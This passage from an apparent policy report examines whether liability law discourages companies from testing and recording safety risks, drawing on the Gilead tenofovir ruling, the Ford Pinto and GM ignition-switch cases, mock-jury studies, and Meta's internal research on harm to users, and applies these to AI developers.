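The majority based its predictions about how companies would behave on legal briefs and an earlier case. The Community Education Group, a health nonprofit, had warned that companies would avoid early studies of backups. The drug industry's trade association had described how companies develop several candidates at once. The statistics the majority cited covered the cost and failure rate of trials, not how companies respond to liability. Other groups made similar predictions, including the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit lawsuits. Its *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* summarises a November 2024 brief in which it argued that the duty would slow innovation and undermine safety.

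The earlier case was *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), in which the same court refused to hold drug companies strictly liable for defective designs. The judges feared that companies "might be reluctant to undertake research programs" or might keep useful drugs off the market. This was also a prediction, and as the Court of Appeal had pointed out, it was about a harsher rule. Strict liability can make a company pay for side effects that nobody could have foreseen, whereas under the 2024 duty a company would be liable only if it knew of a safer drug and acted unreasonably.

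Evans replied by citing a more recent decision, *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp.* (2017), in which the court held that the maker of a brand-name drug can be liable for poor warnings to people who take generic copies. Novartis, too, had argued that liability would discourage research. The court found "no clear or sufficient basis" for that conclusion, and no evidence that innovation had declined in the decades when drug companies were strictly liable for failing to warn.

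The majority answered that the duty in *Novartis* cost much less to obey. Brand-name companies already had to keep their labels accurate, and generic companies had to copy them, whereas a duty to develop TAF meant years of trials. This difference in cost makes the prediction about research more believable in Gilead's case, but it does not supply the evidence that the court found missing nine years earlier.

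Evans also cited a 2013 study by Garber for RAND, a research institute, on the economic effects of lawsuits over drugs. Garber found reason to believe that such lawsuits had both substantial benefits and substantial costs to society, but could not compare them quantitatively. One benefit is that the threat of exposure in a lawsuit may deter companies from misconduct such as hiding trial data or playing down side effects. Garber thought liability was unlikely to determine in many cases whether companies develop drugs for rare conditions, because the markets are often too small to justify development anyway.

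This evidence gives more reason to doubt the majority's confidence than to accept the opposite view. The finding about rare conditions does not show how a company would treat a backup to a drug with a large market. TDF's annual sales peaked at $10.7 billion, so a safer version would have had plenty of customers.

Finally, Evans pointed out that drug companies have kept developing drugs and testing backups in parallel, even though section 1714 dates from 1872 and its general duty has in theory applied to them for decades. Groban replied that nobody could name a case in which a court had applied the duty in this way. If companies did not expect such lawsuits, their past behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act once they did.

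The theory was not entirely new, though. Reed Smith's *No Duty to Innovate*, written by defence lawyers, claims that no court had ever recognised a duty to develop an alternative medicine faster. But the Court of Appeal had cited *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), a federal case under Idaho law about a vaccine that injured the plaintiff. The jury found the manufacturer negligent but not strictly liable. The appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that the manufacturer might have been negligent for failing to develop a safer vaccine it knew about, even if the one it sold was not defective. One such case from another state may have worried few companies, but it is closer to the Gilead plaintiffs' theory than the case about a chicken bone is.

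The 2024 ruling might have provided a better test, because companies could infer from it that an early trial might lead to liability. None of the four opinions issued in 2026 cites any measured change in drug companies' testing during the almost 31 months between the two decisions. Even a careful count of trials might have shown little, because the ruling was soon under review. The Supreme Court agreed to review it on May 1, 2024, less than four months after it was issued, according to *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, a case summary by the law firm GMSR. Under California's court rules, a decision under review does not bind other courts, so a company that plans its trials years ahead had good reason to wait for the final decision.

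Because there was so little evidence, the outcome depended largely on which side had to produce it. Evans would have kept the general duty unless Gilead could justify an exception with "clear considerations of policy". The majority thought a risk of bad consequences was enough to justify one. Groban feared that jurors who knew how well TAF had turned out would condemn a decision that was sensible in 2004. Evans replied that juries already judge equally difficult science in medical malpractice, asbestos and defective-drug cases. In the worked example, the cost of keeping a record also depends on whether hindsight would sway jurors.

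### The Chief Justice's separate ground

Chief Justice Guerrero agreed that Gilead should win, but on grounds that required no prediction about research. In Guerrero's view, California law has always required a person injured by a product to prove a defect, whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability. The plaintiffs had given up on proving one, so they had no case. Guerrero added that the risk-utility test already makes manufacturers consider safer alternatives, so the duty the plaintiffs proposed would matter only for alternatives whose added safety did not outweigh their disadvantages under that test.

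Guerrero's rule would apply to every industry, and it may already have majority support. In a concurrence, Justice Kruger and two colleagues wrote that precedent rules out the plaintiffs' theory, and stressed that the majority had assumed a broader duty only for argument's sake. With Guerrero, they make up four of the seven justices, although one of the four was an appeals court judge sitting temporarily. A future plaintiff who sues a California manufacturer over a product without a defect would probably lose, whatever the evidence about incentives.

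### Which grounds would apply to AI

The reasoning about knowledge applies much less well to AI than to drugs. The hypothetical chatbot developer found a gap between its two versions far too large to be due to chance, and it could run ten times as many simulated conversations the following week. Simulated users may still behave differently from real ones, and a version that is safer for most people may be worse for some, as the majority said of drugs. But an AI developer can often learn before release which of two versions is safer on a given measure. If it can, the majority's view of moral blame would also count against a developer that held back the safer version purely for profit.

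There are also fewer steps between the developer's decision and the harm to a user. A developer generally needs no regulator's approval to release a safer chatbot, and no doctor chooses which version each user gets. The developer can often switch all its users to the new version within days. The family would still face the ordinary problem of proving causation.

The duty would also be easier for the chatbot developer to meet. Groban called Gilead's duty especially burdensome because it went beyond selling a safer drug that was already developed and approved. The chatbot developer had already built and tried the cautious version. Releasing it would have meant losing some user engagement, rather than spending $100 million and running five years of trials. Other AI safety measures are less developed. A developer is much closer to Gilead's position in 2004 if a small experiment shows that a new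 training method reduces dangerous replies, but nobody knows whether it works on a full-sized model.

Evans's argument for a duty is also weaker for AI. It relied partly on patents, which left HIV patients with no other source of tenofovir and gave Gilead a reason to delay. Evans thought carmakers were different because drivers can buy from a competitor, and chatbot users can usually do the same.

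The disincentive argument is the easiest of the majority's reasons to apply to AI, and it has the least evidence behind it. The majority worried most about backup drugs that companies study in case their leading drug fails. TAF began as a backup, but the FDA had already approved TDF by the time Gilead gave TAF to human subjects. The trial compared a possible improvement with a product on the market, as AI developers do whenever they test a new version against the current one. Developers could keep making such comparisons but stop measuring danger, or they could test without keeping a record, which a drug company running a human trial cannot do.

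The ruling does little to remove that temptation, because plaintiffs can still sue over defective products. Groban noted that they can argue that a drug was negligently designed because a better alternative was available at a reasonable cost. They can also sue for fraud or under consumer protection laws if a company withheld material information or misled the public. The family in the chatbot example could bring an ordinary design-defect claim, so they would not need a duty to innovate. The Gilead plaintiffs gave up such a claim for fear of federal drug law, but that problem comes from FDA approval, and a chatbot user would not face it.

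The survival of these claims also makes the majority's warning about other industries harder to accept. Since *Barker* in 1978, plaintiffs in California have been able to use evidence like a carmaker's tests of automatic braking to help prove a design defect. If fear of such evidence stops manufacturers from testing safety improvements, it should have been doing so for almost 50 years. The majority treated defect claims as different because juries judge them on fairly complete evidence about a product that was actually sold. That may make verdicts more accurate, but it does not make a test report less useful to plaintiffs.

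The decision would matter most to an AI developer that sold a reasonably safe product while holding back a safer one. For example, it might delay a new model until customers had finished paying for the old one. If the old model was a product without a defect, Guerrero's rule would protect the developer in California. But some AI developers would rather argue that their software is not a product, to avoid strict liability. A developer that won that argument would have trouble invoking a rule about manufacturers. It would face the general duty of care in section 1714 unless it persuaded a court to grant it a separate exception.

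## Ford, General Motors and written safety trade-offs

No jury saw Gilead's files, so that litigation did not show how such records affect a trial. Since the 1970s, however, American juries have read carmakers' own crash tests and cost estimates for safer designs that the companies rejected, and some have responded by awarding very large punitive damages.

### What the Pinto jury saw

On May 28, 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Lilly Gray, the driver, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

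Ford knew that the Pinto's fuel tank was weak, according to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). It had crash-tested the car, partly to see whether it would meet a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks, and the tank punctured at 21 miles per hour. Several modified vehicles did better in Ford's tests. A rubber bladder inside the tank stopped leaks at 21 miles per hour, and vehicles with the tank above the rear axle passed at 31 miles per hour. The court listed fixes that cost between $1.80 and $9.95 per car. For $15.30 per car, Ford could have combined enough of them to protect the tank in a rear-end collision with a Galaxie-sized car travelling at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

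The jurors saw an engineering study that put the cost of a shielded tank above the axle at about $10, and a film of one crash test. They also saw a report from a meeting of senior managers in April 1971, six months before Ford built Gray's car. The report recommended waiting until 1976 instead of 1974 to put a bladder or a padded "flak suit" in every Ford car, a delay that would save $20.9 million. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that top managers knew about the danger and the cheap fixes when they approved the Pinto.

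The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that result. This made Grimshaw's total about 2.4 times the compensation alone, not far from the tripling assumed in the worked example. But in that example the jury misreads the record, while the appeals court thought this jury had drawn a reasonable conclusion from Ford's records.

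Ford could not easily have avoided liability by writing less. It needed crash tests to prepare for the federal standard, and the court found that industry engineers were expected to redesign and retest any prototype that failed. Copp also remembered two colleagues complaining that managers would not change the design if it cost money. However, Ford said it had fired Copp for absenteeism and poor work, and the court relied on the written reports to corroborate his account. Without them, the jury would have had much less reason to believe him over Ford.

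Better records might even have helped Ford. The company offered accident statistics from Washington State to show that the Pinto was no more likely than other cars to kill or injure people by fire. The trial judge excluded them, and the appeals court agreed, partly because the study behind them covered few Pinto fires and drew on unreliable field reports.

### The Pinto memo

The case is usually associated with a different document. In the common account, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would cost less than fixing the Pinto for $11 per car. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* repeats a version in which Ford rejected an $11 change to each Pinto even though it expected the change to prevent almost 200 deaths.

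Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's staff wrote the memo in 1973 to oppose a proposed federal standard for fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It did not address rear-end collisions or the Pinto specifically. The staff estimated that the change would cost $11 per vehicle, or $137 million for the 12.5 million cars and light trucks sold in the United States each year. They estimated that it would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires, and valued these benefits at $49.5 million. Their figure of about $200,000 per death came from the regulator, and was an estimate of the cost to society, not of what a carmaker would pay in lawsuits. Gray's Pinto had burned in 1972, before the memo was written, and the *Grimshaw* jury never saw the memo.

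Nothing in the appeals court's opinion shows that the jurors who punished Ford had read anything that put a price on a life. They read test results and the cost of fixes, which AI developers also record. The hypothetical chatbot report, which lists counts of dangerous replies and an 8 percent loss of use, is more like these exhibits than like the memo.

### Do jurors punish the analysis itself?

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist, suspected that jurors punish companies for weighing safety against cost, even when the companies do it well. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested this by giving accident scenarios to almost 500 adults eligible for jury service. In the scenarios, as Feigenson (2003) describes them in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a carmaker knew that a faulty electrical system in one line of cars had led to ten burn deaths a year, and decided not to fix it. In some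 versions, the company had first compared the cost of the fix with the value of the lives it would save.

The analysis did not protect the company. The median punitive award was ten times higher when the company had done the analysis, while the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few huge awards, was only 1.5 times higher. The tenfold figure may overstate the effect, because people tend to write round numbers and a modest change in opinion could move the median from, say, $1 million to $10 million. The difference in awards also fell short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

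It is less clear whether the analysis made jurors more likely to award punitive damages at all. According to the working paper's summary, it did, but in the published abstract Viscusi claims only that a sound analysis did not make such awards less likely.

The median award against the company nearly tripled when it valued each life at $4 million, a government-based figure, instead of $800,000, which came from average compensation in lawsuits. Viscusi suggests that jurors used the company's number as a starting point for their own.

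In another of Viscusi's experiments, an airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door when the expected loss from not repairing it was $1,500. On a strict comparison of costs and benefits, the airline was not negligent, but 84 percent of the mock jurors and about 30 percent of about 90 judges awarded punitive damages. If these awards were errors, they were far more common than in the worked example, where a 15 percent chance of a misreading was enough to remove the developer's reason to test. But Feigenson doubts that all the awards were errors. Jurors may reasonably believe that a company should spend somewhat more than the expected loss when lives are at stake, and the law does not clearly forbid that reasoning.

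Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, although the size of the awards depended on how the analysis was presented. The study supports the earlier result, but it is by the same researcher.

### From mock juries to trials

MacCoun objected that experiments like these can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticised the wider research programme that included Viscusi's studies. Exxon paid for much of this research and cited it in its own litigation. Many participants read only a short summary of a case, often one that favoured the injured person. Real jurors hear the defence's witnesses and arguments and then deliberate together, and a judge can reduce their award.

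Vidmar also found that real punitive awards were uncommon. Florida's state courts produced about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, of which slightly over 7 percent, or fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases. An ordinary manufacturer therefore had little reason to fear one, but a manufacturer with a document like Ford's may have had much more, because the low average includes all the cases without such a document. These figures also exclude settlements, where a damaging document can raise the amount paid even if no jury sees it.

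Feigenson suggests that some participants may have recognised the Pinto, since the scenario combined a carmaker, burn deaths and a cost-benefit analysis. If so, the popular story about the memo may have contributed to the penalty Viscusi measured, and jurors might react less strongly to an AI developer's ablation report. The experiment also can't show how jurors would treat a company that never looked for a danger, because the carmaker knew about the defect in every version of the scenario.

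Viscusi also cites real verdicts. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) over a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi thinks it did so partly because GM had analysed the risk of such fires and the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old died when a minivan's rear door opened in a crash. A better latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. The trial judge cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion, and a federal appeals court threw out the Chrysler award in 2001.

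Such analyses can also hurt a company long after it makes them. According to an article in Florida Bar News that defends punitive damages, a Fort Lauderdale jury ordered GM to pay $60 million after seeing a 1973 cost analysis of fuel fires, which GM had kept out of court for decades. But these are well-known defeats, and nobody has counted the cases in which a written analysis helped a carmaker persuade a jury or avoid a lawsuit.

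### The General Motors ignition switch

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) argues that carmakers responded to these verdicts by giving up systematic analysis of safety. Its main example is GM's handling of a faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars. The switch turned too easily, so the engine could shut off while the car was moving, which disabled the power steering and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM's lawyers learned of the problem in 2004, but the company did not begin a recall until 2014.

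GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why. Some employees told the investigators that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. The investigators never found such an order. Valukas concluded in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that the supposed rule had "reached the status of an urban myth that was followed".

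In a 2008 training presentation, GM told employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and "issue" instead of "problem". Part of its list of words to avoid was sensible advice against exaggeration, such as "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "safety". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, attached the presentation to the May 2014 consent order that settled its case against GM.

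The words engineers chose affected how urgently GM treated a complaint. The ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports that they classed the stalls as a "customer convenience" problem. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) says they wrongly thought drivers could still steer. GM also removed references to stalling from a bulletin to dealers, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). A mechanic who searched for that word could have missed the bulletin.

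GM compared the cost of a better switch with its benefits but left out the deaths it could prevent. According to documents that a US House committee released in 2014, employees estimated in 2005 that a better switch would cost 90 cents more per car and save 10 to 15 cents in warranty repairs. DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* notes that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, later said Valukas had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost. That could be true of the employees' intentions, because people who thought the switch was merely inconvenient would not have known they were making such a trade.

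The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, rejected this innocent explanation. It told Valukas that his report was a corporate defence and omitted documents showing that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the group is right, the careful wording hid the danger more from regulators and customers than from GM's own managers.

GM also lacked a record of its own improvement to the switch. In 2006, the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version but kept the old part number. GM's investigators then spent years trying to explain why the problem seemed to disappear in later cars. In 2013, an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt compared old and new switches and found the difference. Valukas did not attribute the missing record to fear of lawsuits, but it slowed the search for the defect.

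GM also had useful records that the people who needed them didn't read, a problem that better note-taking would not have solved. Its files contained a 2007 police report that linked the switch to an airbag's failure to inflate. CNNMoney reported that the lawyers and engineers who handled airbag cases learned of the report only a few months before Valukas finished the investigation.

Viscusi's main evidence that earlier verdicts caused GM's failures is that carmakers made detailed economic studies of safety in the 1970s and 1980s, while Valukas's report mentions none for the switch. The verdicts may explain the change, but so may GM's slow committees and its engineers' misunderstanding of their own cars. The evidence about notes is more direct, because employees said they avoided taking them in the belief that GM's lawyers didn't want them to. This supports the claim that legal duties discourage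 recording, but not that they discourage testing.

### Advice to write less

Lawyers also publish advice of this kind. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a FindLaw guide to writing corporate documents that "minimize litigation risks". The guide warns, for example, that an engineer who doesn't know the law may give the other side in a lawsuit evidence against the company by emailing a supervisor about a possible liability in a design.

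Casper and colleagues conclude from such advice, and from *Grimshaw*, that AI developers will tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires such records. The guide is good evidence that engineers hear this advice, but it doesn't show how many follow it or what they do instead. An engineer might phone the supervisor, which would leave less evidence but still pass on the warning, or might decide that raising the problem is not worth the trouble.

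The law firm Arnold & Porter (2015) drew nearly the opposite lesson from GM, advising companies to pass safety concerns up to senior people. GM's in-house lawyers had reviewed and settled lawsuits over the switch for years before they told the general counsel about it in 2013.

### What the delay cost General Motors

NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law allowed, for failing to report the defect. At the time, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.1 million. By that measure, the 13 deaths that GM then acknowledged were a loss of $118 million, more than three times the fine. A manager who compared the fine with the Malibu verdict might have decided that a written analysis was more dangerous to the company than a late recall.

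At 90 cents each, better switches for the roughly 2.6 million recalled cars would have cost GM about $2.3 million, plus tooling. The company later paid far more. In September 2015, it agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over its concealment of the defect. Its fund for victims accepted 124 death claims and paid about $595 million in all. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that GM's lawyers had also failed to heed warnings that the company could face punitive damages.

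These figures are strong evidence that GM didn't save money by keeping poor records. But they include the cost of bad engineering and slow committees, so they don't show how much GM would have saved through better records alone. They also don't show that employees had a personal reason to keep better records. An employee who took no notes at a meeting in 2005 avoided the risk of having to explain them in court, and GM's shareholders paid most of the costs ten years later.

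## Meta's research on harm to users, before and after it became evidence

Some General Motors employees avoided taking notes about safety, but researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote down a great deal. They surveyed users about harm for years, and some users blamed Meta's products. A former employee leaked part of this research in 2021, and juries were hearing about it by 2026.

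Most of the studies measured harm from the existing products and did not test a safer design. Like a red-team report, they help plaintiffs mainly by proving that the company knew of a danger.

### What the researchers found

The fullest public account comes from Meta's opponents. In November 2025, six US school districts that were suing Meta and other platforms filed *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that quotes Meta's documents and its employees' testimony. Meta answered that the accusations relied on "cherry-picked quotes", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). These are some of the studies in the brief:

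| Year | Study | One result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Survey of 20,000 US Facebook users | 3.1 percent had severe "problematic use" and 55 percent had a mild form |
| 2019 | Survey of 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5 percent had problematic use |
| 2019 | Survey of 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves |
| 2020 | Pilot for Project Mercury | People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety |
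| 2022 | Survey and interviews of more than 1,000 mental health clinicians | 85 percent of the US clinicians thought social media could be addictive |
| 2023 | Year-long study of 4,000 US teenagers | In early results, 28 percent had trouble controlling their use |
| 2023 | Survey of 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries | 20 percent of the teenagers felt they had little control over their use of Instagram |

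Meta counted people as problematic users if they very often felt guilty about Facebook or unable to control their use of it, and it also harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Meta published the 3.1 percent figure as an upper bound. The districts call that description false because the figure leaves out mild cases. According to the brief, Meta never disclosed the 12.5 percent figure or the results of either 2023 study.

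The brief also mentions that when Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one ranked by an algorithm, people spent 40 percent more time in the app each day. A plaintiff could use that result to argue that the older feed was a feasible and less addictive alternative. Meta would have had trouble avoiding this kind of record, because it needed to know how a new feed affected its business.

### Project Mercury

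Meta's researchers designed Project Mercury in late 2019. They planned to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. The survey company Nielsen would help collect the data. Meta's staff thought the design was much better than those of outside studies. In the pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and did not publish the result.

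Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed "expectation effects", in which people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. Legal Reader quotes Stone as saying the pilot was meant to test whether the study could overcome this problem, and that it could not.

Expectation effects are a real problem for the pilot, since nobody can quit Facebook without knowing it, but some Meta employees doubted that they explained the whole result. Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible" to attribute the entire effect to media coverage. Another employee worried that if Meta didn't publish a bad result and it leaked, the company would look like the tobacco companies that had known cigarettes were harmful. Expectation effects are a good reason not to treat the pilot as proof of harm, but a weaker reason to keep it secret, because Meta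 could have published it with that warning.

In December 2020, the US Senate asked the company whether it could tell if greater use by teenage girls was correlated with depression or anxiety, and it answered "No". The districts call this a lie and cite the pilot and earlier surveys as evidence. A company that had done no research could have truthfully given the same answer, so the studies left Meta worse off in this respect. But Meta could have avoided the accusation by telling the senators what it had found and why it doubted the results.

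### The leak and Zuckerberg's email

On September 14, 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked. In one study, 32 percent of teenage girls said that Instagram added to their distress when they were already unhappy with their bodies.

The next day Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote to senior colleagues that he was considering changing how the company studied social issues. The email became public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of an article from The Verge, quotes it at length. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," Zuckerberg wrote, and he thought this had worked "surprisingly well for them". He wrote that YouTube seemed to "intentionally bury its head in the sand". He complained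 that because Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, it appeared to have more of it. He also thought journalists were more likely to use Meta's research to attack the company than to credit it for doing the research.

In this email, a chief executive makes the disincentive claim himself, but the penalty he describes is bad publicity, and none of the published passages mentions lawsuits. Zuckerberg may have had courts in mind, since he put "privileged and confidential" in the subject line, but the email ended up in court anyway. He may also have exaggerated the difference between Meta and its competitors. Snap, for example, began publishing an index of young people's digital well-being in 2022.

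His colleagues wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan, a vice president, called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to problems that already showed a clear correlation with use of the company's products. That limit would have made unsuspected dangers harder to discover. David Ginsberg, another vice president, thought the company needed the research to make a good product.

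Guy Rosen, who led work on platform integrity, then listed several ways to reorganise. The mildest was to put the teams studying sensitive topics under central control, so that the company could restrict access to their work. The most extreme was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when necessary. The executives recommended central control. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warned that announcing the change after he testified to Congress would make him look as if he had been hiding something, and Meta announced it before the hearing.

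Zuckerberg also made the argument publicly that October. In a post, he warned that attacking companies for studying their effects on the world would teach them that it was "safer not to look at all" (reproduced in Weinstein, *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the private email suggests he believed it.

The researchers had their own reasons to be careful. After the leak, the company released their presentations with notes that played down the findings. One author complained to a colleague that "they're absolutely throwing us under the bus". When Meta was planning its 2023 study of 4,000 teenagers, an employee objected to giving it a catchy acronym because that would make the study sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

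Meta ran that study and other large ones anyway, so the leak did not end its research on harm. It is harder to say whether Meta did less research than it otherwise would have, because the districts cannot cite studies it decided not to run.

### Lawyers' advice to the researchers

By October 2022, a federal court in California was handling many of the lawsuits against Meta together. Lawyers were soon visibly involved in Meta's research. According to a Meta document quoted in the districts' brief, the 2023 study began "following resolution of a senior leadership-level legal escalation". Apparently someone had raised a legal objection with senior managers, who let the study go ahead.

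More direct evidence comes from a lawsuit in which the District of Columbia accuses Meta of breaking the District's consumer protection law. Meta had handed over four documents, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. It later asked for them back, claiming they were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025.

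In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because it posed a risk in pending lawsuits. The fourth concerned a presentation that researchers planned to give executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. According to Williams, the lawyers' advice included the words "remove", "block" and "limit".

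Privilege does not cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia, this crime-fraud exception also covers other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice to obscure its liability in the California litigation, and ordered it to produce the documents. Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams did not decide whether Meta had done this.

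Meta called the advice routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", Engadget reported in *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider and accused the company of "sleight of hand" in its new description of the documents, Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*.

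Within ten days, two California courts reached the opposite result from Williams about the same documents. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, describes both rulings. The federal court considered the employees' sworn statements, which Williams had declined to do, and found that the versions of the documents from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

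Meta then asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals for mandamus, an emergency order overruling Williams. The court refused on July 16, 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that it would have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding about fraud. Williams's ruling therefore stands, but the court did not decide whether it was right. In May 2026, the federal magistrate judge in California again rejected the exception, in a dispute over a slide deck that in-house lawyers had wanted to alter. But he ordered Meta to produce more versions of the slides, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

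The four documents are the best evidence in Meta's case that fear of liability affects research. Meta did not dispute that they were genuine accounts of what its researchers had written. They show what the lawyers advised, but not how many studies Meta changed or dropped as a result.

The business groups argue that if legal advice counts as misconduct whenever it makes liability harder to prove, lawyers can safely give hardly any advice about risk. This argument is persuasive when a lawyer tells an engineer not to present a guess as a fact, but less so when a lawyer tries to stop a study, because the study might have found something that users needed the company to know.

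The California courts' approach protects plaintiffs better than it protects users. If a lawyer removes a finding from a presentation, the old version may survive for a future lawsuit while the executives who could fix the problem never see the finding. If a company drops a planned study on a lawyer's advice, there may be no findings to preserve. Plaintiffs can point out that the research stopped, but they cannot read the advice that might explain why.

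### Claims about virtual reality

In September 2025, current and former employees accused Meta of suppressing research on children who used its virtual-reality products. Improve the News' *Meta Faces Whistleblower Claims Over VR Child Safety Research* summarises the critics' claims that Meta ordered researchers to delete evidence of adults' sexual advances to children, reframed studies to hide risks, and stopped collecting data that showed children under 10 using the products.

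Meta replied that its critics had combined a few examples into a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division on social issues, including young people's safety. It also said that privacy rules required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The number of studies is reasonable evidence against the charge that Meta stopped studying harm to users, but not against the charge that it changed what researchers wrote down. If Meta ordered researchers to delete evidence, that would be more serious than the advice in the four documents, because earlier versions might not survive.

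Privacy law may have given Meta another reason not to know its users' ages. The federal law on children's online privacy applies to a general-audience service only if the company actually knows that it is collecting data from a child under 13. As in the worked example, a company can avoid an expensive duty by not finding out a user's age. A researcher who records that a user is nine may create that duty, even if nobody sues over an injury.

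### The 2026 verdicts

In Los Angeles, a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child sued Meta and YouTube's owner, Google. Zuckerberg testified in February 2026. The jury found both companies liable in a $6 million verdict. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury decided that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7.

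If Zuckerberg was right that YouTube avoided looking for harm, Google's loss before the jury suggests that avoiding such research does not reliably protect a company from liability. The school districts also sued the other platforms, although their allegations against them were less detailed than those against Meta. YouTube may still have paid less, or lost fewer cases, than it would have with files like Meta's, but one verdict cannot settle that.

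The New Mexico case depended more directly on what Meta knew. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. Lee (2026) reported for the Associated Press that in March jurors watched a recorded deposition in which lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about the company's research on young users' bad experiences and its response. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding the full scope of the harm to mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*, a judge added $567 million in August to address that harm, bringing the total to $942 million. A separate New Mexico verdict in September concerned data privacy and other public statements.

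A deception claim penalizes a company for the difference between what it knows and what it tells people. Meta could have reduced that difference by doing less research, but also by publishing its results or making more modest claims about safety. The law therefore more clearly discourages companies from recording results without publishing them than from doing research.

Ending the research would not have removed all the damaging evidence either. Fortune (2024) reported that New Mexico's complaint also quoted ordinary employee messages from 2020 and 2021 about adult strangers contacting children on Instagram. Employees would probably have noticed and discussed that problem even if the company had never run a survey.

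On August 10, 2026, a federal appeals court refused to delay a trial of claims by state attorneys general, which was due to start that week, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

### Liability, publicity and cost

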